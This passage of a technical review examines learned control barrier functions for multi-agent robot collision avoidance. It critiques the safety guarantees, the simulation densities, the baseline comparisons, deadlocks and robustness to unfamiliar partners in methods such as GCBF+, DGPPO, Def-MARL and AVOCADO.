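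The proofs for learned barriers are sound, but they apply only if the function satisfies the barrier condition at every relevant state, and training checks the condition only at sampled states. Suppose an agent has seven neighbours, each described by two numbers for relative position and two for relative velocity. A grid with 100 values for each of these 28 numbers has 10⁵⁶ points, before counting goals and obstacles. Even if the condition held at every grid point, it could still fail between them.

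Qin and colleagues approach this problem with statistics. Let ε be the chance that an agent violates the conditions somewhere on a random new trajectory. If training succeeds on all z sampled trajectories with margin γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of the N agents satisfies

ε ≤ μ(log³z / γ²)·R² + μ·log(N·log(4b/γ)/δ) / z.

R measures how flexible the networks are, b is an upper limit on the size of the barrier quantities, and μ is a constant (unrelated to the one in the run-time correction). More data makes the bound smaller if R falls quickly enough as z grows. But the 2021 paper gives no value for μ or R, so we can't turn the bound into a collision probability. The bound also assumes that new trajectories come from the same distribution as the training data. The policy affects which situations arise, so Qin and colleagues collect fresh data after each update and argue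 that the difference between the two distributions becomes negligible once training settles. They leave a full analysis to later work and say that their method can't guarantee 100% safety.

Formal verification would be stronger because it would prove that a trained network meets the condition for every input in a given range. This is difficult because each unit in a common type of network either passes its input on or outputs zero, so n units can divide the inputs into as many as 2ⁿ regions with different behaviour. Verification tools can skip many of these regions, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. In *GCBF+*, Zhang and colleagues call it "difficult, if not impossible" to verify that their method always keeps the system safe. In the DGPPO paper, Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to learn to satisfy the constraints at all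 states.

Some papers distinguish less clearly between a condition and a network trained to meet it. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) first train a policy by reinforcement learning without safety constraints, then freeze it. A second network, trained to imitate a safety filter much as in GCBF+, adds a correction to each command. Its loss also penalises violations of the barrier condition. Deng and colleagues describe the result as "zero-violation" safety, but their table gives a violation rate of 3.3%, compared with 31% for the policy alone and 2.3% for MACPO. It is also unclear what this rate measures, because they define it as one minus the arrival rate, which would make it 17%. The correction clearly helps, but a small average loss does not show that the condition holds everywhere, and the method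 has no exact run-time check like the one in the filter for cars.

### Sensing range, shared policies and time steps

Even with a perfectly trained network, the safety proof would still depend on other assumptions, including that robots detect hazards early enough to avoid them. A sensing range that is long enough for walls can be too short for other robots. With the radii in *GCBF+* and a braking limit of 1 per second squared, a robot that detects a wall at a distance of 0.5 has 0.45 in which to stop, so it can safely travel at up to 0.95 per second. Two robots that detect each other at the same distance have only 0.4 between them, or 0.2 each, which limits each to 0.63 per second.

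The obstacle guarantee in *GCBF+* also covers only the points that the LiDAR detects. With 32 rays, neighbouring rays are about 0.1 apart at the edge of the sensing range, so a thin pole can go undetected until the robot is closer. The proof assumes that the detected points move continuously, but when a ray moves past the corner of a box, its end point jumps to whatever is behind the box, and h may jump too. The requirement at the sensing radius doesn't prevent this, because the jump can happen well inside that radius.

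The guarantee in *GCBF+* also depends on all other agents following the same policy as in training. If one of them runs different software or has a fault, its neighbours lose the guarantee even if they follow their own policy perfectly. Choi and colleagues describe an alternative filter that assumes the other robot will take the worst possible action. It doesn't need the other robot's cooperation, but it has to keep the two much further apart.

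These theorems also all assume that the team starts inside the safe region. Choi and colleagues report that, in one set of drone simulations, safety violations occurred only when an episode began in an unsafe state.

Even a hand-designed barrier with a published proof can fail for reasons the proof leaves out. The braking-distance function above has such a proof, which includes the rule for maximum braking, but its safety rate was just under 100% when Zhang and colleagues compared it with GCBF+. They suspect that the simulation's time steps caused the remaining violations, because the proof treats time as continuous and the simulated controller updates only every 0.03 s.

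## What have comparisons in simulation found?

Most of the simulation results here come from five papers by one research group at MIT, all co-written by Chuchu Fan. Four of them present the 2021 method, GCBF+, DGPPO and Def-MARL, which are already described. The fifth, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023), presents GCBF, the forerunner of GCBF+. In each paper, the new method combined safety and task performance better than the baselines. But the highest scores come from tests in which each agent meets few others, and in crowded tests many agents collide or never reach their goals.

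| Method | Agents in training | Largest test | Runs per setting | Main baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 8 | 1,024 | 10 | MADDPG, PIC, MAMPS, S2M2 |
| GCBF (2023) | 16, or 64 with obstacles | 4,096 | 16 layouts for each of 3 policies | 2021 method, MAPPO |
| GCBF+ (2024) | 8 | 1,024 | 32 layouts for each of 3 policies | GCBF, InforMARL, planning, hand-designed CBFs |
| DGPPO (2025) | 3 to 8 | 512 | 32 layouts for each of 3 policies | InforMARL with penalties, MAPPO-Lagrangian |
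| Def-MARL (2025) | 3 to 16 | 512 | 32 layouts for each of 3 policies | InforMARL with penalties, MAPPO-Lagrangian |

### The 2021 tests

Qin and colleagues compared their method with the baselines on teams of up to 32 agents. MADDPG and PIC learn from rewards alone. MAMPS uses the equations of motion to switch to a safer policy when the learned one is unsafe, and S2M2 plans the drones' paths in advance. With 32 agents, their method still had a high safety rate and reward, while the baselines did much worse. MAMPS and S2M2 had the same equations of motion as their method, so access to the equations can't explain the whole difference.

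For larger tests, the team copied the trained network onto more drones and tested only its own method. The table shows the share of time that drones spent in collision, which in this paper means being closer than the safe distance.

| Scene | 8 drones | 32 drones | 1,024 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.44% |
| Tunnel | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.54% |

These shares mean that about five of the 1,024 drones were in collision at any given moment. The share in the maze was 44 times higher than with 8 drones, even though the team enlarged the arena to keep the density about the same.

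### Why constant density is not enough

The 2023 paper suggests an explanation. In a larger arena with random starts and goals, agents travel farther and so meet more of the others on the way. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects with three experiments:

1. They kept the arena fixed and added agents, so the density rose.
2. They enlarged the arena as they added agents, from 16 agents in an 8 by 8 square to 1,024 in a 64 by 64 square. The density stayed at 0.25 agents per unit area, but the average trip became eight times as long.
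3. They enlarged the arena in the same way but placed each goal at most 4 units from the start.

Success rates for the two kinds of simulated car fell in the first two experiments. In the third, they stayed at or above 97.1% for the double-integrator car and 99.7% for the Dubins car. This is good evidence that the size of the team hardly matters in itself. An agent responds only to what is within its sensing radius, so the number of agents it has to avoid matters, but agents farther away make no difference to it.

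A rough formula for that number makes it easier to compare tests. Suppose an agent drives straight to its goal while all the others stand still. It hits any agent whose centre is within 2r of its path, so the path covers a strip of width 4r. If the trip has length L and there are ρ agents per unit area, the expected number of agents in the way is

4r · L · ρ.

In a square of side l, two random points are about 0.52 l apart on average. All of these tests use r = 0.05, so with N agents, about 0.1 N/l of them are in a given agent's way. The agents also move, which adds encounters, but the formula is good enough for comparing tests.

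| Two-dimensional test | Agents | Side of square | Agents per unit area | Agents in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBF, constant density, trips of up to 4 | 1,024 | 64 | 0.25 | at most 0.2 |
| GCBF, constant density | 1,024 | 64 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| GCBF, fixed arena | 1,024 | 32 | 1 | 3.3 |
| GCBF+, training | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| GCBF+, 128 obstacles | 256 | 16 | 1 | 1.7 |
| GCBF+, 128 obstacles | 1,024 | 32 | 1 | 3.3 |
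| GCBF+, no obstacles, Dubins car | 1,024 | 16 | 4 | 6.7 |
| GCBF+, no obstacles, single and double integrator | 1,024 | 8 | 16 | 13 |

Tests in three dimensions can be much easier. Zhang and colleagues found that the success rate of simple drones hardly fell as more were added, and suggest this is because drones can dodge in more directions. Drones also have fewer others to dodge. With 4,096 drones in a cube of side 16, a straight path would have about 0.3 others in the way on average, a tenth of the number for 1,024 cars in the fixed square.

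When the team also capped trips at 4 units, fewer than one straight path in 100 would have been blocked, and the safety rates of GCBF, the 2021 method and MAPPO were indistinguishable. The paper also reports a 98.9% success rate for 128 Crazyflies under the same conditions, as evidence that GCBF works with realistic dynamics. This result shows that the learned controller can fly a realistic drone to its goal, but it is weak evidence that the controller avoids collisions. Running the nominal controller alone would have been a useful check, because it might have scored almost as well.

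### How crowded were the GCBF+ tests?

The best-known GCBF+ result is a success rate above 98% with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, after training with 8 of each. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in a 4 by 4 square, with 0.5 agents and 0.5 obstacles per unit area. They tested the 1,024 agents in a 32 by 32 square, where agents were twice as dense as in training and obstacles were a quarter as dense. On average, an agent in this test had fewer than one other agent within its sensing radius.

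The obstacles were boxes with sides between 0.1 and 0.5. If the two sides of each box were chosen independently, the boxes in the larger test covered about 1% of the floor, and a straight path to a random goal would have hit about one of them. The test with 256 agents and 128 obstacles used a 16 by 16 square, which kept the obstacle density at its training value and put about two boxes in such a path. GCBF+ passed 98% there too. The smaller test is harder for avoiding obstacles, though the larger one puts more agents in the way.

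The three-dimensional obstacle tests were less crowded than training. Training used a cube of side 2, with 1 agent and 1 obstacle per unit volume. One test had about 0.5 agents and 0.25 obstacles per unit volume, and the other had about 0.6 agents and 0.07 obstacles.

These results are still an achievement, but they do not show that a policy trained with eight agents can handle a crowd 128 times as dense. Even in the test with 1,024 agents, each agent had only about 16 times as many others in its way as in training. InforMARL also did well in the obstacle tests, though not as well as GCBF+. In crowded two-dimensional scenes with obstacles, GCBF had a success rate of about 20%, compared with over 95% for GCBF+.

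In the obstacle-free tests, the single and double integrators ran with 1,024 agents in an 8 by 8 square, which is 16 per unit area, or 32 times the training density. The agents, modelled as circles, covered about an eighth of the floor. GCBF+ had the highest safety rate of any method in these denser tests, but Zhang and colleagues summarise it only as "over 80%" with more than 1,000 agents. At 80%, about 200 of 1,024 agents would collide during a run.

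GCBF+ had its largest leads on the two nonlinear models. On the Dubins car, its success rate was 44 percentage points higher than that of InforMARL, the penalty-trained baseline, and 55 points higher than that of GCBF. On the Crazyflie, it led InforMARL by 45 points and GCBF by 65.

GCBF's success rate was 98.9% with Crazyflies in the 2023 paper but less than 10% on nonlinear models in the 2024 paper. The newer Crazyflie test had up to 16 drones per unit volume, about 250 times the density in the older one. The team had also removed a run-time correction step because it required agents to exchange their commands repeatedly and did not work with input limits. The two scores therefore come from different versions of the method tested at different densities, and neither alone is enough to judge how good GCBF is.

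### Do the tests support separate treatment of obstacles?

The GCBF+ paper argues that a controller needs to distinguish other agents from obstacles, but it doesn't test this directly. The 2023 paper comes closer, because GCBF labels agents and obstacles differently and the 2021 method does not. Zhang and colleagues trained Dubins cars in a team of 64 with 16 point-sized obstacles, then tested them in a 12 by 12 square with up to 32 larger ones. Each of the larger obstacles moved at a constant speed of up to a quarter of the cars' top speed, which the cars were not given in advance.

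With 32 obstacles, the success rate of the 2021 method dropped sharply, while that of GCBF changed little. The paper reports an overall improvement of more than 15%. The sharp drop is what we would expect if the 2021 method treated obstacles as cooperative agents, but the experiment can't show that this was the cause, because GCBF also gives more weight to some neighbours than to others and uses its learned controller only when the nominal command fails the barrier condition. Testing GCBF with and without the labels that distinguish obstacles from agents would isolate their effect.

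### Comparisons with penalties and multipliers

The DGPPO and Def-MARL papers tested whether their baselines could work on many tasks with one fixed setting. Both papers used a range of tasks with three agents each, including reaching assigned goals, spreading out over unassigned goals and forming a line. The flat navigation scenes had three fixed obstacles. Other tasks involved pushing a package or controlling the joints of a simulated cheetah.

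In the Def-MARL paper, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with InforMARL, using penalty weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, and with MAPPO-Lagrangian, using several settings for its multiplier. A penalty weight of 0.02 generally gave good task performance with frequent safety violations, while 0.5 gave safe teams that did their tasks badly. The best baseline changed from task to task. Def-MARL used the same settings on every task and was about as safe as the most cautious baselines, with task performance close to that of the most aggressive ones.

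Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for DGPPO. They also tried a penalty that started at 0.01 and rose twice during training. On the line task, this penalty kept five agents mostly safe but not seven, whereas DGPPO remained safe with both. Replacing DGPPO's learned barrier with the plain distance function lowered safety by about 15% on a package task. This supports the view that the barrier has to account for what happens next, such as braking.

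A "near 100%" safety rate can still include collisions. Def-MARL aims for zero safety violations and came close, with a per-agent safety rate of 97.9% to 99.0% on six navigation tasks. Each task had 96 episodes (three policies, 32 starts each) with three agents per episode, or 288 agents in total. A rate of 97.9% therefore corresponds to six unsafe agents, who must have come from at least two and at most six episodes.

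Both teams also trained policies with 8 agents and tested them on larger teams at the same density.

| Agents in the test | DGPPO, per-agent safety | Def-MARL, per-agent safety |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| 128 | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| 512 | 98.5% | 99.5% |

At 512 agents, about eight would collide per run with DGPPO and two or three with Def-MARL. DGPPO's collision rate hardly changes between 32 and 512 agents, which fits the finding that team size matters little when the surroundings stay similar. Zhang and colleagues say DGPPO can't be deployed at a much higher density than in training, because reinforcement-learning policies are sensitive to such changes.

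The papers used different versions of the task, so the two columns do not show that Def-MARL is safer. Both papers measure task performance by a cost that combines distance to the goal with control effort, so the results do not show how many agents arrived. The columns also can't be compared with the GCBF+ results, because the DGPPO navigation scenes last 128 steps, compared with 4,096 for GCBF+, and their agents have much less time to collide.

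### Does GCBF+ avoid the conflict between safety and arrival?

Zhang and colleagues say a major advantage of GCBF+ is that it has no trade-off between safety and performance. This is true of the training loss, whose safety and control terms don't conflict. The trained agents also did well on both in the obstacle tests, where their success rate was above 98%, which requires almost all of them to arrive without a collision.

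The claim fails in crowded scenes, where the methods showed a trade-off between safety and reaching goals. As density rose in the obstacle-free tests, the reach rate of GCBF+ fell, while the rates of InforMARL and the planning baseline stayed near 100%. GCBF+ still had a higher success rate than either because they had many more collisions.

The constant α in the barrier condition also affects this trade-off in GCBF+. At α = 0.01, agents were so cautious that fewer reached their goals, and at α = 100, fewer stayed safe. Results changed little between 0.1 and 10, which makes α easier to tune than a penalty weight. However, Zhang and colleagues tested this only on the double integrator, one of the easier models.

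The reach rate also leaves out delay. With 1,024 double-integrator agents, about 90% reached their goals within ten times the number of steps the nominal controller needed. If that controller needed five seconds for a trip, an agent could take 50 seconds and still count as a full success. In a warehouse, such a delay could be nearly as bad as not arriving.

The 2023 method shows the same conflict between safety and reaching goals when obstacles are present. Zhang and colleagues increased the number of agents and obstacles together, with four agents for every obstacle. The safety rate never fell below 99.12%, but with 128 agents and 32 obstacles the success rate was only 84%, so at least 15% of agents stayed safe without reaching their goals. The researchers attribute this to crowding.

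The conflict persists in newer work. With the protective layer that Guo and colleagues tested in 2026, many agents also stayed safe but did not reach their goals.

### How agents get stuck

Deadlock is the main reason safe agents fail to reach their goals. The safety filter that GCBF+ learns to copy adjusts only the current command, so it does not account for the progress a detour would later bring.

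Whether this traps an agent depends on the shape of the obstacle. If an agent's goal is directly behind a long flat wall, the nominal velocity has one part toward the wall and one part along it. As the agent nears the wall, the filter removes the part toward it. The part along the wall carries the agent to the point nearest the goal, where that part shrinks to zero and the agent gets stuck. If something pushes the agent to one side, the nominal controller brings it back to the same point.

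A round pillar, by contrast, stops the agent only if the agent touches it at the point exactly opposite the goal. Suppose the goal is a distance D behind the pillar's centre and the agent touches the pillar at an angle θ from that point. If the nominal velocity is proportional to the distance from the goal, its component along the pillar's surface is proportional to D sin θ and points away from the point opposite the goal. With any small offset, the agent therefore slides around the pillar and continues.

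The same reasoning may explain why the boxes in the GCBF+ tests caused so few failures. A box traps an agent only if the goal is directly behind one of the box's faces. The faces were at most 0.5 units wide, while goals in the largest arena were about 17 units from the start on average, so agents usually slid off a corner. Long walls or dead ends would be a harder test of the same policy.

In one such test from the DGPPO paper, Zhang and colleagues placed a single agent on one side of a large obstacle and its goal on the other. The GCBF+ policy stopped behind the obstacle. DGPPO's policy went around it, because its training minimises the total penalty over the whole run, and an agent that waits forever keeps being penalised for its distance from the goal. The test clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but it is one scene chosen to show the older method's weakness, and it doesn't measure how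 often DGPPO gets stuck in a crowd.

Other agents can form walls too. Two parked agents of radius 0.05 leave room for a third only if their centres are at least 0.2 apart. At 16 agents per unit area, with random goals that don't overlap, each parked agent would have about 1.5 others too close for a third agent to pass between them. At the density of the obstacle tests, it would have about 0.1. A narrow gap between two parked agents is also a worse trap than a pillar, because an approaching agent settles into the notch between them and a small push to either side moves it against one of the two.

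Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the falling reach rates. GCBF+ relies on the nominal controller to reach goals, and that controller can't resolve deadlocks, which become more common as density rises. InforMARL gets a separate reward for reaching goals, so it can learn to leave the direct route temporarily, but it also learns to take risks, which lowers its safety rate. The researchers are looking into a high-level planner that can resolve deadlocks. A planner that decided which agent moves first would help with parked agents and narrow corridors, but it would lose some of the advantages of distributed control if it needed every agent's position.

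### Were the baselines treated fairly?

The 2021 method, GCBF and GCBF+ all train with the robots' equations of motion and build on a nominal controller that already reaches the goal. Penalty-trained methods can learn without either. Qin and colleagues partly corrected for this by giving MADDPG and PIC the nominal command as an input, and the GCBF+ team did so by rewarding InforMARL for staying close to that command. Even so, when GCBF+ beats InforMARL, we can't tell how much of the lead comes from the barrier function rather than the equations of motion.

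The comparisons for DGPPO and Def-MARL are cleaner because neither these methods nor their baselines use the equations. But DGPPO uses twice as much simulated experience per update as its baselines, so Zhang and colleagues doubled the data for the three best baselines on one task. The effect was inconsistent, as the baseline with the smallest penalty weight did better with larger batches and worse with longer training. DGPPO stayed ahead in both cases.

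A badly chosen reward can make a penalty method look worse than it is. For the Dubins car, the 2023 team gave MAPPO 10 points for reaching the goal and subtracted 0.1 for each step in collision. Two cars that drive straight through each other at top speed overlap for about four steps, so each loses about 0.4 points. With this reward, driving through other cars can be the best policy. In the obstacle test, MAPPO reached most of its goals but had a safety rate close to zero, which reflects these reward weights more than it reflects reinforcement learning.

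The GCBF+ team chose InforMARL's weights more carefully, with different values for different robots. But they tested its sensitivity to the collision weight only on the double integrator, where values from about 1 to 10 worked well. On the Dubins car, where InforMARL trailed by 44 points, they set the weight to 1, at the bottom of that range. A larger weight might have narrowed the gap. They also tuned GCBF+ somewhat, keeping α fixed but varying the weight on the control term of the loss by a factor of 100 across the five robot models.

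The 2023 paper compared two hand-designed barrier controllers for cars modeled as double integrators. One computed all the cars' commands centrally, and with the other, each car computed its own.

| Cars | Central: safety rate | Central: time per step | Separate: safety rate | Separate: time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 9 ms | 94.5% | 0.5 ms |
| 32 | 100% | 13 ms | 82.0% | 0.6 ms |
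| 64 | 100% | 39 ms | 73.4% | 1.0 ms |
| 128 | 100% | 244 ms | 55.0% | 1.6 ms |

The central controller was perfectly safe but too slow for large teams. Zhang and colleagues consider it fast enough for up to 64 cars, although its computing time at that size, 39 ms, is already longer than the simulator's 30 ms step. When they slowed the control rate to match the controller's computing time for 128 cars, its safety rate fell to 55%. For 16 or 32 cars with reliable communication, however, this table shows no safety advantage for a learned controller.

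The separate version was weak partly because the team had each car assume that its neighbours would follow their nominal controllers, which ignore collisions. In the GCBF+ paper, each agent instead took responsibility for half of the barrier condition. With α = 0.1, that version was about as safe as GCBF+, but far fewer of its agents reached their goals. A further version with input limits came close to 100% safety on the double integrator, but its reach rate was also low. So the main advantages of GCBF+ over good hand-designed filters are that more agents reach their goals and that it works for robots whose barriers are hard to design.

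Computing limits kept several baselines out of the largest GCBF+ tests. Tests of the central barrier controller stopped at 32 agents, which reflects a limit of the method itself. Tests of the separate barrier controllers and the planning baseline stopped at 256, but only because the team simulated every agent on one computer. Real robots would each do their own share of the calculation. The planner was also too slow with LiDAR data to include in the obstacle tests. At 1,024 agents, the team could compare GCBF+ only with InforMARL and GCBF.

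The planner was also at a disadvantage because it assumed that neighbours would keep a constant velocity, which is a poor guess for single integrators, since they can reverse instantly. Its safety rate was lowest for single integrators and higher for robots with momentum. A planner whose agents shared their intended paths would be a stronger baseline, but it would need a radio link, which GCBF+ does not.

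In the Def-MARL paper, Zhang and colleagues left out MACPO because earlier work had found that it performed about as well as MAPPO-Lagrangian and took much longer to train. Graphics card memory limited Def-MARL's training to at most 16 agents.

The main comparisons also don't rank GCBF+, DGPPO and Def-MARL against one another. A fair ranking would require testing all three in the same crowded scenes, with the same episode length and tuning effort, and counting safe arrivals as well as collisions.

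## What happens when conditions differ from training?

Most simulated tests run one policy on every agent, so each robot meets only partners that behave as its partners did in training. This can inflate a safety score, because robots may avoid each other through a shared habit rather than by reacting to each other's motion. For example, two robots that have both learned to pass on the right will pass each other safely, but either might collide with a robot that passes on the left. A test with identical agents never includes such a robot.

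A partner that does not avoid collisions can be more dangerous than a wall. In the earlier braking example, two robots 1 m apart approach each other at 1 m/s each. If one does its half of the braking and the other keeps its speed, they collide after about 0.6 seconds at a closing speed of 1.4 m/s. Braking harder would only delay the collision, because a robot that stopped at once would still be hit a second later. To avoid the collision, the braking robot has to move aside. It could not tell from the label "agent" in GCBF+ that its partner's avoidance had failed.

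### Replacing some of the agents

A tester can check for this by giving some agents a different controller and leaving the starts, goals and obstacles unchanged. Those agents could run the nominal controller, hold a straight course, stop partway or use another avoidance method such as ORCA. The score should cover only the agents that still run the policy under test, because a crash between two of the others is not a failure of that policy.

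Koirala and Campbell (2026) ran a version of this test in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*. Their policy learned by imitating CADRL, which in this study could see every agent. Under the learned policy, each agent observes only its nearest neighbour, but the agents also exchange learned messages, short lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. Koirala and Campbell trained the policy with four agents and tested it with up to eight. In some tests, two of the agents ignored the others and headed for their goals. The table shows success rates per agent.

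| Controller | 4 agents, all cooperate | 4 agents, 2 ignore the rest | 8 agents, all cooperate | 8 agents, 2 ignore the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with messages | 97% | 80% | 92% | 79% |
| Version without messages | 31% | 36% | 52% | 48% |
| CADRL, sees every agent | 100% | 90% | 98% | 95% |

With this change, the collision rate of Koirala and Campbell's policy rose from 3% to 19% with four agents and from 6% to 19% with eight. The usual test would have missed this increase. Koirala and Campbell describe the policy as robust to the change, and most agents did still arrive safely. But CADRL's performance dropped less, so a controller with a full view of the scene could have avoided at least some of the extra collisions.

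The score of the version without messages barely changed after the swap, but only because its agents already coordinated badly. A small drop is therefore a good sign only if the score was high before the swap. The test was also small, with 10 scenarios and four training seeds per setting.

### Estimating whether a neighbour will cooperate

ORCA assumes that each neighbour makes half of the velocity change u needed to avoid a collision. *AVOCADO* (Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues, 2024) replaces that half with an estimated share, α, which is 0 for a neighbour that ignores the robot and 1 for a neighbour that does all the avoiding. The robot then changes its own velocity by at least (1 − α)u. The method uses hand-designed equations rather than a trained network, and it needs no radio link.

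The robot estimates α by measuring how much the neighbour's velocity has changed along u and dividing by the size of u. If the pair needs a change of 0.5 m/s and the neighbour has supplied 0.1 m/s, the ratio is 0.2, which would leave 0.4 m/s for the robot. Velocity measurements are noisy, and an error of 0.1 m/s looks the same as a small swerve. AVOCADO therefore adjusts α gradually, and gives new evidence more influence as the predicted collision gets closer.

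The first guess matters because the estimate takes time to adjust. In head-on tests, a robot that started with a high estimate of the other agent's help hit an agent that gave none. A robot that started with a very low estimate collided with another robot also using AVOCADO. Treating the other robot like a wall only wasted space in the braking example, but it can cause a collision when both robots swerve. A first guess of one half worked with both kinds of agent.

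Martinez-Baselga and colleagues then compared AVOCADO with four other planners in groups of 10 to 25 agents. They varied the number of cooperating robots from one to the whole group and ran 128 random scenes for each combination. The other agents avoided one another but ignored the robots. AVOCADO had the best success rates overall. RVO-RL, a learned planner tuned for cooperative teams, did best when everyone cooperated but got worse as non-cooperating agents appeared. We would expect this pattern if testing with identical agents inflates the score. SARL, another learned planner, was meant for agents that do not cooperate. It had trouble with other robots running SARL, apparently because both kept dodging the same way.

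The team also ran 33 trials with three real robots and up to three pedestrians, who decided for themselves whether to give way. When a pedestrian did not cooperate, the robots took over collision avoidance. However, the method assumes that nobody tries to cause a collision, and the simulated robots were faster than the agents they had to escape. The method also cannot distinguish a neighbour that is ignoring the robot from one that is busy avoiding someone else.

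An earlier paper, *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties* (Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020), builds the uncertainty into a safety filter. A statistical model predicts a range of possible motions for each neighbour, and the filter allows only commands that are safe for all of them. In the tests, a robot had to cross a space with 3 to 12 other agents, about half of which ignored everyone. Over 1,000 trials, the robot collided in 15.0% with a standard barrier filter and in 1.5% with the robust version. In the runs without a collision, it kept about the same distance from other agents with either filter, so the robust version did not prevent collisions by keeping the robot much farther away. But Cheng and colleagues had fitted the model to simulated interactions among the same kinds of agents, so the test does not show how the filter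 would handle an unfamiliar kind.

### Teams of different robots

Partners can also differ in how they move. A car-like robot can't step sideways, so a robot that can move in any direction should do more of the swerving when the two meet. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the barrier condition between the robots accordingly. It gives a larger share to a robot that can accelerate more strongly back toward its intended velocity, and limits each share to what the robot can physically do. Like AVOCADO, this controller is not learned.

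The tests used mixed teams of five robot types, including robots that can drive only forward, in an 11 by 11 m area without fixed obstacles. These results are for 30 robots, averaged over 50 trials.

| Method | Robots that arrived | Safety violations per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility divided by ability | 89.6% | 5.1 |
| All robots modelled as able to move in any direction | 29.9% | 25.2 |
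| Neighbours assumed to move in the worst possible way | 1.0% | 1.4 |
| No safety filter | 87.1% | 59.7 |

A violation here means that two robots came closer than a required distance. That distance includes a margin, so a violation doesn't always involve contact. The worst-case filter had the fewest violations, but almost no robots reached their destinations. Assuming worst-case behavior from every unfamiliar robot is therefore impractical in a crowd.

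The table overstates the benefit of dividing responsibility by ability, because the method in the second row also ignores how robots turn. In a narrower experiment with 30 robots, only the division changed. The filter had no solution in 3.48% of cases under an equal split and 1.92% under a split by ability. For the forward-only robots, the rate fell from 13.5% to 6.6%. The division depends on both robots' limits and intended velocities, which an unfamiliar robot might not share.

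In *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) extend GCBF+ to mixed teams. They calculate how much each robot's velocity could change in each direction within a short time, given its current motion. The network receives this profile for the robot and its neighbours, so a new type of robot needs no new label. They trained the policy with eight robots of four types and tested it with up to 128 robots, using 32 scenarios per setting.

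The per-agent safety rate averaged 97.7% on the robot types used in training. It fell to an average of 86.1% when car-like robots were left out of training and added only in the test, which means about six times as many robots collided. When forward-only robots were the new type, the rate averaged 98.2%. But a forward-only robot is a car-like robot that can't reverse, and the training team for that test included car-like robots. The policy therefore transferred better to a variation on a familiar type than to a type with a new constraint.

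The profile was still much better than a label naming the robot's type. In the largest team, the safety rate of the unfamiliar car-like robots was about 42 percentage points higher with the profile than with the two methods that used labels. However, all the robots ran the same policy, so this experiment tested unfamiliar bodies but not unfamiliar behaviour.

### Training with varied partners

A study of drone racing gives the clearest evidence that agents can become too used to their partners. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small quadrotors to race through seven gates at up to 22 m/s. They compared several kinds of training:

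- **Single-agent:** the drone learns to fly fast without observing any opponents.
- **Independent:** four drones learn together, each with its own network.
- **Self-play:** the drone races against earlier versions of itself.
- **League:** three quarters of the time, opponents are earlier versions of the drone. Otherwise they come from a fixed pool of 20 single-agent and independent policies.

Independently trained drones avoided their training partners almost perfectly because each had settled on a different line through the course. When Geles and colleagues raced each policy against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average, so training among other agents was not enough by itself. League-trained drones completed about 90% in races of four copies and 56% in races of eight, although they had trained with at most four.

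Geles and colleagues report 50% fewer collisions with league training than with single-agent or independent training. The reduction was larger against single-agent training alone. Averaged over races of different sizes, the crash rate fell 70%, from 78.0% with single-agent training to 23.3% with league training. In a further 64,000 simulated races among mixed opponents, league training again had the highest completion rate, and its average lap was only 0.03 seconds slower than that of single-agent training. Some of the lead in completion rate may be due to familiarity, because the test opponents were trained in the same ways as those in the league's fixed pool.

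The team also raced real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, the league-trained drone finished every time, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. In four races with three autonomous drones, the drones averaged 92% and Schaepper 58%. A drone and Schaepper's aircraft touched once in mid-air. Schaepper was usually behind and took more risks to catch up, which caused many of his crashes. A drone in front has little to avoid, so these few races are only modest evidence that the policy can handle a human at close quarters.

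The drone-racing study supports only part of the case for varied training, because racing is competitive. Racing is a good test of avoidance without help, since a racer can't count on its opponents to make room. But the drones also learned to block opponents, while a warehouse robot should let others pass. The study does not show whether varied training would teach a team to divide the work of avoiding collisions efficiently or take turns at a doorway.

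### Noise, delay, lost messages and new layouts

Even with familiar partners, a robot can have worse information than it had in training. Koirala and Campbell trained a policy with no messages missing, then switched messages off for part of each test run, with 50 runs of four agents at each level of loss. Success fell gradually as the loss increased. In their example runs, all the robots still arrived with messages off 75% of the time, but only one did at 95%. The policy plans several steps ahead and updates that plan at every step, so a robot that receives nothing can follow its last plan for a while. A single long outage could be much worse than scattered losses of the same total length, because the old plan would run out.

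Geles and colleagues prepared their drones for poor information by adding measurement noise in training and sometimes hiding opponents. On the real course, a motion-capture system supplied the drones' position data, so the races did not test whether this preparation would be enough with onboard cameras.

A delay in carrying out commands leaves less distance for braking. In the earlier sensing-range example, the safe speed limits were 0.95 per second toward a wall and 0.63 toward another robot that also brakes. If every command takes effect 0.1 seconds late, the limits fall to 0.85 and 0.54. The loss is proportionally larger between two robots because both keep moving during the delay. A policy that learned to drive near the original limit would collide with this delay, even if its partners behaved exactly as in training.

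New layouts can keep robots from reaching their goals even when they stay fairly safe. When Kim, Cho and colleagues raised the number of randomly placed obstacles from 8 to 32 for a mixed team of 32 familiar robots, the safety rate fell from 99.4% to 95.3%, and the success rate fell further, from 97.0% to 82.3%. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues note that AVOCADO would need a separate route planner in a maze because it only chooses the next velocity.

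### Searching for failures

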